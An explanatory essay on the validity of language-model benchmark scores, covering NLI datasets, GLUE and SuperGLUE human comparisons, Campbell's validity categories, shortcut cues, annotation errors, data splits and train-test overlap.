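# Internal and external validity in the evaluation of language models, and why a benchmark score can be mistaken for understanding

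## What a benchmark score is, and what people conclude from it

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, compare these models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and it serves as a sign of progress on a broader task, such as answering questions about a passage. Many people read a high score as a sign that the model understands language. Whether they are right to do so is a question of validity, a concept from the experimental sciences. Internal validity concerns whether the ability the testers meant to measure produced the score. External validity concerns whether the result would hold on other texts, for other users, and in ordinary work.

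In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish a task from a benchmark. A task is a language skill that researchers want a model to show, and a benchmark represents that task with a specific collection of texts and a specific metric. Most problems in interpreting scores arise because, as Bowman and Dahl concede, nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures its task faithfully.

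### Items, splits and scores

A good deal of the argument over understanding has turned on one task, natural language inference (NLI). Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label for this last case is "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed their annotators the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with a sample hypothesis for each label:

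| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | This may be so, but the caption leaves it open. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

About 2,500 online workers wrote hypotheses for real photo captions. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 caption-hypothesis pairs, divided into three parts. A model learns from the training set, which has 550,152 labeled pairs. Researchers use a development set of 10,000 pairs to choose between versions of the model, and they keep the remaining 10,000 pairs, the test set, for the final score. That score is usually accuracy, the share of items that the model labels correctly.

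The test set has to be kept separate from the training data because a model can memorise the examples it was trained on. One of Bowman and colleagues' classifiers relied mostly on the words and word pairs in each pair of sentences. It labelled 99.7% of the training pairs correctly but only 78.2% of the test pairs.

An accuracy score also means little without a baseline to compare it with. SNLI has nearly equal numbers of each label, so random guessing gets about a third of the items right, which is its chance level. Where one label is more common, a program that always gives that label beats guessing. On WNLI, a test of 146 items about what a pronoun refers to, such a program scores 65%, so that accuracy is no achievement there, though it would be a modest one on SNLI. In May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported that no system on the public ranking had yet done better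 than 65% on WNLI.

SNLI draws on photo captions, which are a narrow kind of English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MultiNLI, or MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of speech and writing. Only five of the genres appear in its training set. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes a "matched" test set that covers those five genres and a "mismatched" test set that covers the other five.

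Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the other dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), by having people write examples that a model would misclassify. A worker received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit the label, and immediately saw how a current model classified it. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people checked the items the model had misclassified, and only confirmed ones went into the test set. The team then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

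### Fine-tuning and prompting

The same benchmark can produce two different kinds of score. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, first learned from unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then trained a separate copy further on each benchmark's own training set, which for MNLI contains 393,000 labelled pairs. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and for several years nearly every high score came from it. On GLUE, a collection of nine tasks, Nangia and Bowman report that BERT averaged 80.5 when fine-tuned on the full training sets and 68.5 when fine-tuned on at most 500 examples per task.

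Prompting does not change the pretrained model. The tester writes the item as text, with an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples, and reads the answer from the model's reply. At first, prompted models scored well below fine-tuned ones. On COPA, a test in which the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, ChatGPT scored 58.0 without examples in early 2023. Guessing gives 50, and the best fine-tuned systems scored above 97.

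Prompting has since become the normal practice, and the pattern of scores has changed with it. RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, scored 90.8% on MNLI after training on SNLI and MNLI, but 31.1% on ANLI, a little under chance. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a current model prompted without training on either dataset scored 71.8% on MNLI and 77.9% on ANLI. RoBERTa did much better than the current model on MNLI, which it was trained on, and much worse on ANLI, which was designed to be hard. A fine-tuned model's score therefore depends on its training set as well as the model, and it is unwise to compare it with a prompted model's score as if both measured the same thing.

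### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the "superhuman" reports

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) from nine existing English datasets. These include MNLI and tests of whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, and what sentiment a film review expresses. A website scored each system and ranked it by its average over the nine. Wang, Singh and colleagues aimed to favour models that share knowledge of language across tasks. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), NLP researchers came to treat the ranking as a general marker of progress in their field.

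Nangia and Bowman measured people on the same tasks to find out how much room was left for improvement. Their workers averaged 87.1, while the best system at the time, May 2019, scored 83.9. On June 6 Microsoft reached 87.6 with its MT-DNN model and announced "a milestone toward the goal of understanding natural language". By early July the top score was 88.4.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) followed GLUE with eight harder tasks, on which people scored 89.8 and the best BERT system 71.5. Models closed that gap in about twenty months. In January 2021 Microsoft reported 89.9 for a single model, DeBERTa, and 90.3 for several copies working together, and a Google system had also passed the human score. Sam Bowman, who helped make both benchmarks, told VentureBeat that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect much further progress.

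News headlines presented benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. Fortune published *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) after a model scored 82.44 against a human 82.304 on a test where the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia article. HotHardware reported the DeBERTa result under the headline *Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark*. Microsoft's own post was only slightly more careful. It described an important milestone toward general AI, but acknowledged that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. The benchmarks also contributed to this interpretation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) criticizes many early ones for treating scores as if they openly revealed a model's intelligence or reasoning, and putting "language understanding" in a test's name can encourage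 the same conclusion.

The human scores were a weak basis for comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the SuperGLUE scores were produced. People and models were mostly not tested on the same set of items. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the human score covers 100 of the 3,245 items. The workers had seen a few dozen practice items at most, and they earned $3.60 an hour on one task and $23.75 on several others. Some of the official answers were also plainly wrong, so a reader who understood the passage would lose the point. For example, one BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true".

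Bowman and Dahl describe a subtler advantage that models have over people. Most American speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but a pedant could argue that it does. A person taking the test gives their own judgement, while a model with thousands of labelled examples can learn which answer annotators usually give, and so can outscore any one of them. Nangia and Bowman's figures fit this account, since the gap between people and BERT was wider on the GLUE items where all five of their workers agreed (people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5) than on the full sample.

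None of this shows that people were really better. Declerck and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that, because there was no fair comparison, and their criticism concerns the fine-tuned systems of those years, not later models. Even a fair comparison would not have settled what a winning score is evidence of.

### Five claims in one number

A reader who goes from "90% on a language understanding benchmark" to "it understands language" has accepted several claims on the way, usually without noticing. They are these:

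1. The model answered x% of these items correctly.
2. It would answer about x% of new items correctly, if the same procedure produced them.
3. It found its answers by the ability that the test's makers meant to test.
4. It would do as well on other data and in real use.
5. It understands language.

Claim 1 is a count, and the others are inferences. In methodologists' terms, claim 2 is a matter of statistical conclusion validity, claim 3 of internal validity, and claim 4 of external validity. How much a score can support claim 5 depends on construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is named for.

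A score can be correct for the items it was measured on without predicting performance on others. The SNLI classifier labeled 99.7% of its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on new pairs was more than 21 points lower. Using a separate test set normally keeps people from overestimating a model's accuracy on new items, but this safeguard fails if the test items were also in the model's training text.

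Even if the score holds on new items of the same kind, the model may have achieved it in a way nobody intended. CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, concerns whether a speaker is committed to the truth of something mentioned in passing. Declerck and colleagues noticed that the answer is mostly "true" when the words of the hypothesis appear unchanged in the premise, and "false" when a phrase like "don't think" comes before them. A program that only matched strings could use this pattern without assessing what the speaker believes. It would do about as well on a thousand further items from the same source, since they would have the same pattern.

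A model can also use the right ability on one dataset but fail to apply it elsewhere. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) gives the example of a program that judges whether a text is favourable. The program has learned that words like "good" signal approval, which is a valid reason for its verdict rather than an accident of the dataset. But it makes mistakes on newer terms of praise, such as "heartwarming", that were not in its training texts.

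RoBERTa's results are harder to interpret. It scored 92.6% on unseen SNLI pairs, so claim 2 held, but its score collapsed on ANLI. Part of the collapse comes from selection, since ANLI's test items were chosen because they fooled models of this family, and any imperfect model would do badly on a collection of its own mistakes. But RoBERTa still got only 47.6% on the first-round items, which workers had written to fool BERT, not RoBERTa. We can't tell from the totals whether it had learned the wrong thing (a failure of claim 3) or the right thing too narrowly (a failure of claim 4 alone). Claim 4 can also be true when claim 3 is false, if an accidental cue runs through all the text that a model will ever process in use.

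The last step can fail even when the first four claims hold, as with a program that identifies the language of a text by counting short sequences of letters. Given a paragraph or so, it can tell Dutch from Danish on the test set, on fresh items, in newspapers and in private letters, and telling languages apart is exactly the ability under test. Yet nobody would conclude that the program understands Dutch. Claim 5 extends from the task to language at large, so it follows only if the task requires understanding, and a score on the task cannot establish that.

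## Internal and external validity defined, and where researchers draw the line differently

The American psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" in 1957 for research on people. According to Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, he was unhappy that studies in everyday settings gave poor evidence about causes, and that laboratory studies, which were designed to test causes, might not apply outside the laboratory. He used "internal validity" to refer to whether a treatment had made a difference in the particular case under study, and "external validity" to refer to which other people, settings and measurements the effect would extend to.

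*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), written for people who run experiments on teaching, lists eight things that can be mistaken for the effect of a treatment. Suppose a school tries a new way of teaching reading and tests the pupils before and after. Their scores may rise because they are half a year older, because they have taken the test once already, because the markers have grown more lenient, or because the weakest readers have left. If the school picked these pupils for their very low scores, many would have done better the second time anyway, since a very low score is usually partly bad luck. All of these threaten internal validity. The first test would threaten external validity if it alerted the pupils to what was coming, so that the method worked only on pupils who had taken such a test.

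### Four questions about one drug trial

In 1979 Campbell and Thomas Cook expanded the two kinds of validity to four by adding statistical conclusion validity and construct validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, keep the four and tie each to a question researchers face when interpreting a result. A hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure tablet can illustrate the differences. Doctors randomly divide 200 patients into two groups and give one the tablet and the other nothing. After three months, average blood pressure has fallen by 9 points in the tablet group and by 3 in the other.

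Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the tablet and the fall in pressure are associated, and how strongly. Blood pressure varies widely between patients, so the gap of 6 points could be due to chance in which patients were assigned to each group. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the margin of error is 2 points either way, but if it is 8 points, nobody can tell from this trial whether the tablet group did better.

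Internal validity concerns whether giving people the tablet caused the gap. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, on average, but they can still become different during the trial. If thirty patients stop taking the tablet because it isn't helping and miss the last reading, the doctors average the readings of the patients who did well.

Construct validity is about whether the cause and the effect are named correctly. The patients given tablets also expected to get better, and the others did not. If that expectation accounts for the whole drop in blood pressure, then handing out tablets worked and the drug did nothing. The effect may be misnamed too, because blood pressure measured in a clinic partly reflects how nervous the patient is about clinics.

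External validity is about whether a result also holds for other patients, doses, hospitals and ways of measuring. Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) gives the example of a researcher who expects gene therapy to work in patients with little cancer but not in those with a lot.

Campbell defined internal validity narrowly. In the trial above, the conclusion that giving out tablets lowered blood pressure is internally valid even if the drug is inert. According to Cook and Shadish, many of his readers assumed that an internally valid study had also identified the cause correctly, which here would mean that the drug itself lowered blood pressure. The psychologist Lee Cronbach used the term even more broadly. He wrote *u*, *t*, *o* and *s* for the units (people, say), treatments, observations and settings actually in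 a study, and capital letters for the wider classes they stand for. In this notation, Campbell's internal validity is only the link between *t* and *o*. Cronbach's is the step from all the small letters to all the capitals, which includes everything Campbell had called external validity.

In 1986 Campbell tried to end the confusion by renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity", but few people adopted the term. "Local" limited the causal claim to the study at hand, and "molar" meant that the claim was about the treatment as a whole, whichever ingredient caused the effect.

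Shadish and colleagues insist that all four kinds of validity are properties of inferences, not of experiments or methods. One trial can support a sound conclusion about tablets and an unsound one about the drug. Shadish and colleagues' opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unintended signals from his questioners. The inference that Hans could calculate was therefore wrong, even though he tapped out the correct answers.

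### Cause and effect in a language benchmark

Elangovan and colleagues, in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, apply the terms internal and external validity to language models. They treat the model's having learned the right aspects of the language as the cause, and its performance on the test as the effect. The terms fit awkwardly because researchers don't give an ability to some models and withhold it from others, as doctors do with a drug in a trial. They have to infer what produced a good score from the score itself.

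They explain internal validity with a hypothetical case. A researcher wants a program that sorts customer emails into satisfied and dissatisfied, and collects 500 emails from company A and 500 from company B. Company A gives better service, and its emails carry the marker "FROM-ORG-A". A deep learning model, which learns its own features from the data, gets over 90% right. A simpler model, built on carefully chosen features of meaning, gets 75%. The code is well tested, and a significance test confirms the difference. But the deep model has relied on the marker, while the simpler one has relied on words such as "great" and "mediocre".

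If 450 of company A's emails are favourable and 450 of company B's are unfavourable, a rule that calls an email favourable whenever it carries the signature gets 900 of the 1,000 right, whatever the customers wrote. Fresh emails from the same two companies will give the same 90%, and a larger sample will only make the researcher surer of the figure. If the researcher then tests both models on a third company's emails, half of them favourable and none carrying the signature, the rule calls them all unfavourable and is right half the time. The simple model should stay near 75%, provided that customers there praise and complain in much the same words.

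The conclusion that the deep model is better at judging sentiment is therefore false even for the 1,000 emails on which it won, so this is a failure of internal validity. Elangovan and colleagues accept that the sentiment model that had learned "good" but not "heartwarming" may be internally valid. Its missing vocabulary is a problem of external validity. Training it on more recent reviews would teach it the word, whereas more emails from the same two companies would only reinforce the signature rule.

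The contrast is not sharp, though. A model that relies on the word "good" will misread "not good" and sarcasm, both of which appear in any ordinary batch of reviews. Elangovan and colleagues account for this with a middle category, the heuristic, which lies between a spurious correlation and an understanding of what the words mean together. A heuristic is a surface pattern that generally works and has some linguistic basis. They consider spurious correlations the most damaging to generalisation. But they give no rule for how rough a heuristic can be before it stops counting as one of the right aspects of the language, so internal validity in their sense has to be a matter of degree.

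They propose six checks, which come to these questions:

1. How many spurious correlations or wrong labels do the training and test data contain?
2. Is the training data varied and plentiful enough to teach the right features?
3. How well does the training procedure withstand spurious correlations and wrong labels?
4. Could an analysis of the model's decisions identify its dependence on spurious correlations?
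5. Is the experiment well designed, and can others reproduce it?
6. How well does the test set reveal what the model has learned and where it is weak?

The first four questions are hard to answer in practice because, as Elangovan and colleagues admit, researchers lack good tools for finding surface patterns in large collections of text. Question 4 would expose the email signature quickly, but only because a single cue dominates in that case, and a deep model can learn thousands of rarer ones. Elangovan and colleagues see more promise in good test sets (question 6), which work even when nobody can examine the model's internals. Question 2 could just as easily be listed under external validity, where the same paper puts training samples that don't represent the population.

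Campbell himself would probably have classed the email case as a problem of construct validity, because the mistake lies in describing the deep model as a better judge of sentiment. For him, internal validity covered only whether replacing the simple model with the deep one raised the score from 75% to 90%, and it did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same narrow sense. It covers trials on people, some of whom get access to an AI system, and internal validity concerns whether the access made the difference. Researchers can't conclude how the AI made the difference unless they test the mechanism directly.

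### Other places to draw the line

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers on faults in machine learning evaluation, in fields from computer vision to recommender systems, and sorts the faults into internal and external. The paper distinguishes a task, such as recognising what is in a photograph, from a "learning problem", which is one dataset together with one metric. Internal faults arise within a single learning problem. External validity concerns whether progress on that learning problem carries over to the task, or to other datasets for the same task.

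They treat differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overuse of the same test set, and comparison with weak baselines as problems of internal validity. Some of these matter more than they sound. For example, a system's score on BLEU, a metric that compares a program's translation with human ones, can vary by as much as 1.8 points depending on settings that researchers often don't report. On one translation dataset, the top two systems differed by 0.14 points.

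Liao and colleagues' external problems include metrics that miss what matters, hasty comparisons with people, and datasets that misrepresent the task. They also class accidental cues as external. In one of their examples, classifiers were trained to detect a collapsed lung in X-ray images. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, so the classifiers learned to look for the drain and did badly on newly diagnosed patients. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by over 20% on the clinically relevant cases.

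For Elangovan and colleagues, this would be a clear failure of internal validity. The two groups mostly disagree because they are checking different inferences. Liao and colleagues are usually checking the claim that a new algorithm beats an old one on a given dataset, and chest drains do not make that claim false. The algorithm did score higher on those images, and the error is to conclude that it is better at finding collapsed lungs. Elangovan and colleagues are checking that claim about ability, which is already false for the images in the test.

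Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, sort the faults of language benchmarks under all four kinds of validity. They classify poor annotation, exploitable patterns and test items in the training data as internal faults. External faults include a heavy bias towards English, neglect of dialects, and a narrow choice of subjects. Missing significance tests fall under statistical validity, and tests that are poor proxies for a general ability fall under construct validity. Researchers can still disagree about where a fault belongs. Gevers and colleagues treat a model's sensitivity to the wording of its instructions as a statistical fault, while *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal on standards for testing general-purpose AI, treats it as internal.

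That proposal defines internal validity as the extent to which results represent the truth in the test setting and are not due to faults of method. It counts noise among these faults, and cites a test of hard science questions that gave noisy results over ten runs with the same wording. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), which compares benchmarks with IQ tests, comes close to equating internal validity with repeatability. It describes internal validity as the self-consistency of a concept, so that a valid measurement gives similar results on similar data. It classes agreement with other tests, prediction of later performance and much else as external validity. The signature rule meets this definition of internal validity because it scores 90% every time. Psychologists usually call this property reliability, which makes a second term for it unnecessary.

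*The Gold in Bias* (2026) draws the line differently again. It includes data quality, the accuracy of the algorithm and adherence to technical standards in internal validity, and treats scores on GLUE and similar benchmarks as partial indicators of *external* validity. Liao and colleagues would say that GLUE's own external validity is in doubt.

Four awkward cases show where the definitions differ: a test whose official answers are sometimes wrong, an NLI dataset in which the word "not" gives away the label "contradiction", a test in a single dialect of English, and a test with too few items to distinguish two models. Not every author discusses all four, so some entries below apply an author's definition to a case that author doesn't discuss.

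| Case | Elangovan and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Gevers and colleagues | Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li | Usage adopted here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong official answers | Internal | Internal, but external if they come from biased data or from real differences of view among annotators | Internal | External, since the score repeats | Internal |
| "Not" gives away the label | Internal | External | Internal | External, since the score repeats | Internal |
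| One dialect only | External | External | External | External | External |
| Too few items | Internal | Internal | Statistical | Internal, since a new sample may give a new score | Statistical conclusion |

From here on, a result is internally valid if the ability that the testers meant to measure produced the score within the test itself. This is the broad sense of Elangovan and colleagues, except that questions of chance have their own heading, as in Cook and Campbell. Liao and colleagues' line suits comparisons between algorithms, but people who take a score as a sign of understanding are making a claim about what produced it. On that line, the claim could be false for every item in a test with perfect internal validity. Chance needs a separate heading because adding items fixes a small sample but doesn't remove a signature.

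A drawback of the broad sense of internal validity is that it comes close to construct validity. A workable division is to call the fault internal when a model can get the right answers by a route that the testers would reject. The fault is in the construct when even a person who did everything the testers wanted would not have shown the ability in the test's name, as with a vocabulary quiz labelled "reading comprehension".

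### Whether internal validity has to come first

Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the *sine qua non*, without which no experiment can be interpreted. Elangovan and colleagues, drawing on clinical research, likewise write that a study's external validity is irrelevant if the study is not internally valid. They require internal validity before any generalisation, even to a second dataset.

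The reasoning is that an effect must exist before it can generalize. If the tablet did nothing for the patients in the trial, there is no benefit to look for in other hospitals. Likewise, if the deep model never classified emails by sentiment, it makes no sense to ask whether its ability to do so will carry over to a third company.

There is a good objection to this. Suppose the two companies merge their complaints departments, and the program will only ever receive their emails, signatures included. The deep model will sort 90% of them correctly and the simple one 75%, so a manager who chooses the simple model for methodological reasons will get 150 more emails wrong in every thousand. External validity matters here because the forecast that the deep model would get about 90% right was a claim about data outside the experiment. The forecast was true, and the manager could have checked it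 on a sample of the department's emails without knowing anything about causes.

Nobody then knows when the shortcut will stop working. The signature rule works as long as company A treats its customers better than company B does and nobody edits the footer. A manager who believes that the program goes by what customers write has no reason to monitor either condition. Suppose service at company A declines until half of its emails are complaints. The rule now gets 250 of company A's 500 emails right and still 450 of company B's, so its accuracy is 70%, lower than the simple model's. Worse, the new errors are all complaints filed as praise, and the department most needs to find those emails. The X-ray classifiers were dangerous in the same way, because they failed on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

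Sound reasons can also stop working, as "heartwarming" shows. But someone who knows that a model relies on words of praise can guess what would make it fail, and can test it on new slang. Someone who has discovered that a model relies on the signature can likewise watch for changes to the footer. So a shortcut that users know about may be safer than a respectable method they have never examined, at least where the model's job is narrow and unlikely to change.

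On balance, Elangovan and colleagues are right about claims of ability and wrong about bare forecasts of accuracy. Campbell and Stanley never meant internal validity to take priority in all research. Shadish and colleagues point out that they were writing about experiments, whose purpose is to test causes, so their famous remark is partly a tautology. Nearly everyone who quotes it omits a sentence a few lines later that makes generalisation to real settings the goal of research on teaching. Cronbach thought the priority was mistaken and dismissed internal validity as "trivial, past-tense, and local". He preferred a timely study of representative cases, even if it was less rigorous. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, describes the four kinds of validity as "parallel, not hierarchical", meaning that a study can be strong in one and weak in another.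 That is true, but it leaves open which kind a given claim depends on. The claim that a model understands what it reads depends on internal validity.

In practice, researchers often find an external failure first, and it leads them to an internal one. For example, they found the chest drains after the classifiers had done poorly in clinical use. Success on a second dataset is weaker evidence about internal validity than failure is, because both datasets may contain the same cue.

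### Experiments that were never meant to generalise

Campbell and Stanley warned that internal and external validity often conflict. In language testing, a researcher who writes test sentences by hand can keep out words that give away the answer, but may end up with sentences that no one would write otherwise. Readers may then dismiss the result as irrelevant to real use.

The psychologist Douglas Mook argues in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experiments criticised for failing to generalise were never meant to. They may be designed to test a prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or to show that something *can* happen, however rarely it does. Similarly, *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983) argues that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

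Suppose a theorist holds that no program trained only to predict words could learn to match a verb with a subject twenty words earlier. If one such program does it reliably on a few hundred sentences, the theory is wrong, even if the sentences are contrived. Internal validity still matters a great deal, because the result refutes the theory only if the program had no easier way of choosing the verb.

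The same defense applies to the ANLI dataset. The people who wrote its test items set out to fool a model, so RoBERTa's score of 31.1% does not predict how often it would fail on ordinary text. The score does show that a model with 90.8% on MNLI can do no better than chance on other items of the same task. Mook's argument does not apply to the headline that a computer "can now read better than you do", because that is a claim about reading in general.

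## Choosing the data and dividing it into training and test sets

Anyone who claims that a computer reads better than people has to say which texts the claim covers. Before a drug trial, medical researchers define a population, usually everyone with the disease, and draw their patients from it. Similarly, if a test set fairly represents a population of texts and a model gets 90% of the test right, it should get about 90% right across that population.

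*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* points out that nobody has defined that population for GLUE. GLUE scores still support claims about GLUE itself, such as that one model beats another on it. But if a company needs a program that is right about its customers' letters at least 70% of the time, a GLUE score can't show whether the program will meet that requirement, because nobody knows whether such letters belong to the population that GLUE samples.

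Failures are also hard to explain without a stated population. When a model does badly on new data, researchers often say the data were "out of distribution", meaning they came from a different population than the training data. That explanation fits every failure, since any two collections of text differ in some way. It can also hide a fault in the model, which may have learned the wrong thing from the start.

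Naming the source of the texts helps, but it may not be enough. The same paper discusses BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, which researchers trained to find reports of one protein attaching a phosphate group to another in abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. On the test set, 62.5% of the cases that BioBERT found were real. Experts then checked 30 of its high-confidence findings from a wider set of PubMed abstracts, and only 6 were real. The paper suggests that BioBERT may have relied on surface patterns, such as how close together the protein names were. The sampling may also have contributed. One in eight test items was a real case. If real cases are much rarer in PubMed as a whole, a larger share of the findings will be false, even if the model is just as good at distinguishing real cases from others.

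### Texts, annotators and wrong answers

The people who write and label the items are part of the sample too. SNLI, for example, represents what online workers write about photo captions much better than it represents English in general. Annotators also make mistakes, as in the BoolQ answer about shower gel.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how common such faults are in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark with tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a feature to add, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. Those tests are the answer key, so a bad test can cause incorrect scoring just as a wrong label can. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and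 a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

Faults in the tests can lower a score or raise it. Some tests reject correct programs because they require a detail missing from the task description, while others are so lax that an unfinished program passes. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are lax, because it guessed a missing requirement, or because it had already seen the solution.

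### Standard, random and deliberately hard splits

Many datasets come with a standard split, a fixed division into training and test sets that researchers share so that their scores are comparable. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) investigated how much the ranking of systems depends on this split. Their task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The standard split for this task uses Wall Street Journal articles, with sections 0 to 18 for training and 22 to 24 for testing.

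Gorman and Bedrick reran six taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result at the time. On the standard split, the taggers ranked as published, and every difference was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance. Gorman and Bedrick then split the same sentences at random 20 times, retraining every tagger each time. In four of the five comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, the higher-placed tagger was still significantly better in at least 19 of the 20 splits.

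The exception was the Stanford tagger, which had scored 97.35% on the standard split against 97.22% for the LAPOS tagger. It was significantly better in only one of the 20 random splits, and it was worse in two. When the taggers were compared on a version of the articles that one experienced annotator had relabelled, it was worse in 14 of the 20. Someone who read only the standard result would have considered the Stanford tagger an advance. Gorman and Bedrick recommend that researchers compare systems on many random splits.

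Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too easy. In a random split the test sentences come from the same collection as the training sentences, while users will give the program new texts. They compared several ways of splitting the data on seven tasks:

- In a random split, chance decides which items go into the test set.
- In a split by length, the longest tenth of the sentences form the test set, so the model has never trained on a sentence as long as those in the test.
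- In an adversarial split, the test set is a cluster of items chosen to be as unlike the training items as possible.

They then tested the same kinds of model on new samples from similar sources. For emoji prediction, the new sample was tweets from a later day than the training tweets, and for news classification it was headlines from the last year in the collection. For tagging, it was reports from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

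To make the results comparable across samples, Søgaard and colleagues measured how much each model reduced the error rate relative to guessing. If guessing gets a share *b* of the items right and the model gets a share *s* right, the reduction is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). For example, a model that gets 90% right where guessing gets 50% reduces the error rate by 80%. The table gives this percentage for five of the tasks.

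| Task | Random split | Split by length | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| Identifying a word in the sentence | 52.7 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Classifying news headlines | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Predicting an emoji | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |

Random splits overstated performance on the new sample in all seven tasks. The hard splits usually gave closer estimates, but the split by length still overstated performance on five tasks and the adversarial split on four. Random splits could also rank models in the wrong order. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their tagger, its score fell from 96.2 to 95.2 on random splits but rose from 92.7 to 93.0 on the Xinhua reports.

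Whether this counts against random splits depends on the population of text the results are meant to cover. Someone who only wants to tag more of the Wall Street Journal has little reason to care about Xinhua. But the new text wasn't especially different from the Journal. A simple program that looked at common words could distinguish the Journal's development section from its test section 64% of the time, and from the Xinhua sample 69% of the time. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) ranked six taggers on two datasets and acknowledged that their estimates hold only if the datasets fairly represent a coherent population. Søgaard and colleagues reply that their own results show how unrealistic this assumption is. Using many random splits is a good way to find out whether a ranking is stable, but there seems to be no good substitute for collecting new text to find out how a model will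 do on future text.

### Overlap between training and test items

Gorman and Bedrick noticed that the taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, and suspected that the taggers had seen parts of the test articles in training. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and once in the test set. A random split divides the sentences of such an article between the training and test sets.

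This is a mild case of leakage, in which a faulty split lets test information into the training data. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, found a much worse case in AIMed, a dataset about which proteins interact. A sentence that names three proteins produces several items that are almost identical except for the pair each one asks about. In a random split, a model may train on one pair and be tested on another from the same sentence.

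The remedy is to split the data by document, so that everything from one abstract goes into the same set. When Elangovan and colleagues did this, BioBERT's F1 score fell from 77.9 to 64.4, and two other models lost 13 and 14 points. F1 combines the share of interactions a model finds with the share of its findings that are right.

They also measured overlap directly, with a procedure that works on any text dataset:

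1. Take a test item, drop very common words such as "the", and count how often each remaining word occurs.
2. Do the same for every training item.
3. Compare the test item's counts with each training item's by cosine similarity. To compute it, multiply the two counts for each word, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists of counts, treated as vectors. The result is 0 if the items share no words and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions.
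4. Keep the highest similarity, which belongs to the training item most like the test item.
5. Average these highest values over all the test items.

The procedure also works with runs of two or three words instead of single words. For three-word runs, the overlap in AIMed was 73% with the random split and 21% with the split by document.

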